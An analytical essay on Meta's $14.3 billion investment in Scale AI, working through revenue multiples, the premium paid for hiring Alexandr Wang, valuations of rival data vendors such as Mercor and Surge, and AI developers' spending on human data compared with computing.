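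DeSouza was also changing the company's leadership. On 1 December Scale appointed Paul Vogel, formerly Spotify's finance chief, to succeed Cinelli on 11 January 2027, Sina Finance reported. Sina Finance also named Ernst & Young, the Mayo Clinic, Meta and the US Defense Department as customers. Of these, only Meta develops leading AI models.

Scale still wanted to sell to AI developers other than Meta. In *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, posted on Scale's blog on 5 December, Fenkell (2026) wrote that Scale had turned down revenue from Chinese AI labs and that American developers needed to know their work stayed "on their side". Google and other competitors of Meta were also worried about this, because their work with Scale might reach Meta.

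## What the price says about the value of human data

Meta's $14.3 billion investment is only indirect evidence of what human data is worth. The price of a data vendor reflects the profit that buyers expect it to make over many years. AI developers' yearly spending on human data could double and vendors could still become less valuable, if competition forced them to cut their margins. A buyer may also pay more for a vendor than its data business justifies because it wants something else the company has.

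### The premium over the 2024 price

A common way to compare company prices is the revenue multiple, which is a company's valuation divided by its yearly revenue. Meta's price gives two very different multiples for Scale, depending on the year:

$29.2 billion ÷ $0.87 billion (2024 revenue) ≈ 34

$29.2 billion ÷ $2 billion (forecast for 2025) ≈ 15

The 2024 funding round valued Scale at $13.8 billion, or about 16 times its revenue that year, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion, which would lower the multiple Meta paid from 34 to about 21. But Wang had predicted that Scale's annualized revenue would reach $1.4 billion by that December, so SemiAnalysis may have reported his forecast as actual revenue.

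At the 2024 price, a 49% stake would have cost much less:

0.49 × $13.8 billion ≈ $6.8 billion

Meta paid about $7.5 billion more than its 49% stake would have been worth at Scale's 2024 valuation of $13.8 billion. The premium could cover Scale's growth since 2024, the hiring of Wang and his colleagues, an assured supply of data, and knowledge of how Meta's rivals train their models.

Growth could explain all of the premium or only a little, depending on which revenue figure Meta believed. Investors in 2024 paid 16 times that year's revenue. If Meta trusted the $2 billion forecast, it paid slightly less per dollar of expected sales than they had, and none of the price was a premium for hiring Wang. But Scale's 2025 revenue was just under $1 billion. At 16 times $1 billion, a 49% stake would be worth about $7.8 billion, and Meta would have paid $6.5 billion for everything else, including Wang.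 Meta was already a shareholder and a customer, so it may have known that Scale had been missing its targets.

The valuation from the 2024 round was also out of date by the time of the deal. Early in 2025 Scale was discussing a share sale at a valuation of $25 billion. Meta's 49% stake would be worth about $12.3 billion at that valuation, which reduces the premium it paid to roughly $2 billion. A valuation under discussion is weaker evidence than a completed sale, but it suggests that some investors were willing to pay for most of the rise in Scale's valuation since 2024 before Meta made its offer.

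The price alone doesn't show how much Meta paid for growth and how much for Wang. The total would be the same if Meta paid $6 billion for growth and $1.5 billion for Wang, or $1.5 billion for growth and $6 billion for Wang. Separating the two would require knowing what Meta would have paid for Scale without Wang, or for Wang without Scale, and neither figure is public.

Assured supply probably accounted for only a small part of the premium, because Meta pays for its data separately. If Meta has pledged to buy nearly $500 million of data and services a year, as Forbes reportedly estimated, the premium would have bought only priority over other customers. The pledge also makes Scale more valuable, and 49% of that gain goes to Meta. Knowledge of rivals' methods is harder to price, and it would have become outdated quickly, since developers change their training methods often and Wang's lab released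 its first model ten months later.

### Data or talent

The best argument that Meta was paying for data is that the supply of good human data was becoming a limit on progress. *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the data industry, reports that most recent improvements in AI models have come from new training techniques that use small, tailor-made datasets by experts in fields such as finance and programming. AI companies pay premium prices for this data, and its vendors are among the few AI businesses making a profit. On this view, Meta recognized the limit and bought half of a large supplier before the price rose further.

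Scale was an odd choice if Meta mainly wanted expert annotation. OpenAI had been leaving Scale because it wanted more specialised knowledge than Scale offered, and Meta's own lab soon turned to Scale's competitors. Meta could have ordered expert annotation from Surge AI or Mercor without buying any shares.

The timing and the people involved favour the view that Meta was paying for a hire. Zuckerberg needed a leader for his new laboratory, and the deal gave him Wang. Meta was also making other very expensive offers that summer. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* mentions reports of nine-figure packages for leading AI experts. About ten Scale employees went with Wang, so one can work out a price per head:

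$7.5 billion ÷ 11 people ≈ $680 million each

The smaller premium of $2 billion works out to about $180 million per person. Both amounts are nine-figure sums, though Wang was surely worth far more to Meta than most of the others.

But buying shares is an inefficient way to pay for people, because the extra money went to all the selling shareholders, including investors who would never work at Meta. Meta probably bought shares instead of offering Wang a huge salary because Scale's investors would have fought the loss of their chief executive, and a high price for their shares made them willing to let him go.

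Meta probably made this deal in June 2025, and chose Scale over a vendor with a better reputation for expert work, because it wanted to hire Wang. But the hire does not necessarily account for most of the $14.3 billion. Meta also received almost half of a company with close to $1 billion in yearly revenue, and other investors had been discussing a price not far below Meta's.

### What Wang's lab released

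Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presented the lab's first model on 8 April 2026. Muse Spark handles images and text, reasons through problems and uses software tools. Meta released an upgrade on 9 July, and its *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* reports large gains in coding and in operating a computer. Meta launched an image model, Muse Image, the same week.

In October Meta released more capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) reports state-of-the-art results on benchmarks for coding, memory, and agents that do personal or professional tasks. Sixteen months after hiring Wang, Meta had gone from trailing Google and OpenAI to leading on some tests.

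This is roughly what Meta wanted from the hire, but Wang's contribution is impossible to isolate because the lab also recruited many other people and trained the Muse Wonder models at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt. Meta has not disclosed how much of the training data came from Scale.

One of Meta's experiments bears on the value of human data. Meta compared Muse Wonder Full with an earlier model, Muse Spark 1.3, on tasks it had targeted in post-training and tasks it had not, giving each model varying amounts of time to reason. When the two models scored equally on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted ones. Meta attributes this to the newer model's larger and stronger base model, the model before post-training. If that is right, the same post-training data is worth more to a developer that has already spent heavily on computing, and Meta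 would have had good reason to buy both data and computing.

### How investors priced Scale's rivals

Other data vendors' valuations are a useful check on Meta's price, because their investors bought shares without hiring away the founders. In February 2025, four months before Meta's deal, the expert-annotation vendor Mercor raised money at a valuation of $2 billion. Its annualized revenue was then $75 million, according to TechCrunch's *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate*. Investors had therefore already valued a data vendor at about 27 times revenue before Meta's deal, but Mercor was much smaller than Scale and growing much faster. Turing, a larger and slower-growing vendor than Mercor, raised money in March 2025 at a valuation of $2.2 billion, only about 7 times its 2024 revenue of roughly $300 million.

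Surge AI was closer to Scale in size. It had more than $1 billion in revenue in 2024, exceeding Scale's. In July 2025 it was seeking its first outside investment at a valuation above $15 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Surge AI Reportedly Targeting $1 Billion in First-Ever Fundraise*, which relays a Reuters report. Later that month, Bloomberg put the valuation at $25 billion or more, according to Sacra's *Surge AI*. Both figures came from negotiations in which Surge could cite Meta's price, so they are not independent evidence that Meta paid a fair price.

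As the market grew, Mercor's valuation doubled from $10 billion in October 2025 to $20 billion in November 2026, when *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) announced a $750 million round. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that some of that money went to employees selling their shares and that Mercor has not disclosed how much.

| Vendor | Date | Valuation | Revenue used | Multiple |
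|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Scale | 2024 | $13.8 billion | $870 million, 2024 | 16 |
| Mercor | February 2025 | $2 billion | $75 million, yearly rate | 27 |
| Turing | March 2025 | $2.2 billion | About $300 million, 2024 | 7 |
| Scale | June 2025 | $29.2 billion | $870 million, 2024 | 34 |
| Surge | July 2025 (talks) | $15 billion to $25 billion | Just over $1 billion, 2024 | 15 to 25 |
| Mercor | October 2025 | $10 billion | About $450 million, yearly rate | 22 |
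| Mercor | November 2026 | $20 billion | About $3 billion, yearly rate | 7 |

The prices investors paid for stakes in Handshake and Labelbox are less useful for this comparison because they date from early 2022, when Handshake was mainly a job site for students and ChatGPT did not yet exist.

The multiples in the table are only roughly comparable, because extrapolating a yearly rate from recent sales gives a fast-growing company a lower multiple than its past revenue would. Sacra's *Mercor* estimates that Mercor had reached a yearly rate of $3 billion by the end of October 2026. Its revenue for the first half of the year was $614 million, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Doubling that gives about $1.2 billion, which makes the $20 billion valuation 16 times revenue instead of 7.

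Those figures are also gross, meaning they include everything customers pay. Sacra notes that Mercor passes 60% to 70% of this money to its contractors and keeps the rest as net revenue. At a gross rate of $3 billion, it would keep $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion, and the valuation would be 17 to 22 times that. Scale also pays contractors out of what its customers spend, but it has not published the share.

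If investors valued Scale in late 2026 as they valued Mercor, at 7 to 16 times gross revenue, it would be worth roughly $7 billion to $16 billion on sales of a little over $1 billion. Even the top of that range is little more than half the $29.2 billion valuation implied by Meta's purchase. Scale's multiple might be lower than Mercor's because Mercor is growing far faster, though Scale's applications business and Meta's reported pledge might justify a higher one. Still, Meta would probably struggle to sell its stake for its carrying value of about $13.8 billion.

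Mercor's rise also helps explain why human data can be scarce without making every vendor valuable. Its revenue was running at less than $35 million a year at the end of 2024. If a startup can become larger than Scale in under two years, customers can evidently move their work easily. The scarce input is skilled people's time. Mercor's experts earned more than $85 an hour on average and received most of what its customers paid.

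Investors may also be counting on buyers other than model developers. Model developers provided 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, but the company plans to sell tests and training to ordinary businesses that want their own AI agents. Jai Das of Sapphire Ventures, which invested in the November round, told Riley that he expected such businesses to become larger buyers as freely available models improve. Scale is making a similar bet with its applications business.

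### Whether the market grew or work only moved

Later revenue is a better guide to demand than what the heads of rival vendors told reporters in June 2025. *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026), a profile, reports that Surge took in $1.4 billion in 2025 but gives no source for the figure. The Information's documents imply that Mercor took in about $360 million that year, since its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than in all of 2025. Adding Scale's revenue of just under $1 billion brings the three vendors' 2025 total to roughly $2.8 billion, up from roughly $1.9 billion in 2024.

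Combined revenue at Scale and its rivals rose by almost half, whereas it would have stayed flat if customers had only moved their work. Surge and Mercor together gained about $740 million. Google, the largest known customer to pull back, had perhaps $110 million left to spend with Scale that year. Even if all of that had gone to Surge and Mercor, it would explain only about 15% of their growth. The combined figure includes Scale's applications business, and the Surge figure is uncertain, but Mercor's 2026 results also suggest that spending grew overall. Mercor earned about $250 million more in six months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

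Mercor's growth also began before Meta's investment. Its annualized revenue more than doubled between the end of 2024 and February 2025. The deal probably brought Mercor some customers sooner, and the company has told potential investors that OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among its largest customers. But Mercor grew mainly because AI developers were buying much more expert annotation.

Mercor faced its own trust problem in early 2026, when attackers got into its systems through LiteLLM, widely used software that connects programs to AI models. According to Sacra, hackers claimed to have taken four terabytes of data, and five contractors sued over the alleged exposure of their personal details. Meta paused all its work with Mercor while it investigated. That July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) described Mercor as having lost Meta's business over the breach.

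Mercor kept growing after the breach. Its annualized revenue passed $2 billion in June, and it told investors that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still among its top customers. Scale, by contrast, had lost Google's work over the possibility of a leak. Developers may fear a direct competitor more than hackers, since a competitor knows how to use their training plans. Or they may have needed Mercor's experts too much by 2026 to leave. Either way, a reputation for neutrality seems to have been worth more to a vendor than a clean security record.

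### Spending on human data and on computing

AI developers do not publish what they spend on human data. *Feeding the machine* reports rough estimates from investors and industry insiders of more than $10 billion a year, nearly all of it from about five companies, or about $2 billion each. By this estimate, Meta paid more for 49% of Scale than the whole industry spends on human data in a year. But Scale, Surge and Mercor together earned less than $3 billion in 2025, so the estimate may be too high or include other kinds of training data.

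An older and much lower OpenAI forecast put the company's spending on training data at $500 million a year, falling to $200 million towards the end of the decade, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. Mercor's sales suggest that spending across the industry has not followed that forecast so far.

Spending on computing is far larger than spending on human data. The Decoder reported that OpenAI expected to spend more than $9 billion on training in 2025 and up to $19 billion in 2026. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from capefearadvisors, puts OpenAI's total costs in 2025 at $34 billion, with close to half going to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. OpenAI's spending on human data would equal about 6% of a $9 billion training budget under its own earlier forecast, or 22% if it spends $2 billion on the data.

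Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Mercor's sales to all model developers in the same period were about $560 million, or 6% of that amount.

Part of the data budget now goes to training environments, which are software copies of workplaces or programs where an AI agent can practise a task and have its work graded. According to the research group Epoch AI, Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing have all moved into this business. Mercor also bought the startup Deeptune, which had recreated hundreds of business applications. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the investment firm Wing VC, estimated that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on environments for coding and computer use, and that this could grow three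 to five times into 2026. Even if that spending reached $250 million a year, it would be less than 2% of Anthropic's computing costs at their 2026 rate.

Developers spend less on human data than on computing overall. In 2024 Scale and Surge took in about $1.9 billion from all their customers, while OpenAI alone spent $3 billion on computing for training, according to Epoch AI. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, ddkang argues that high-quality data for post-training costs more than the computing. This could be true of the final run that produces a single model, but developers also pay for the computing used in experiments before that run and in answering users' requests afterwards.
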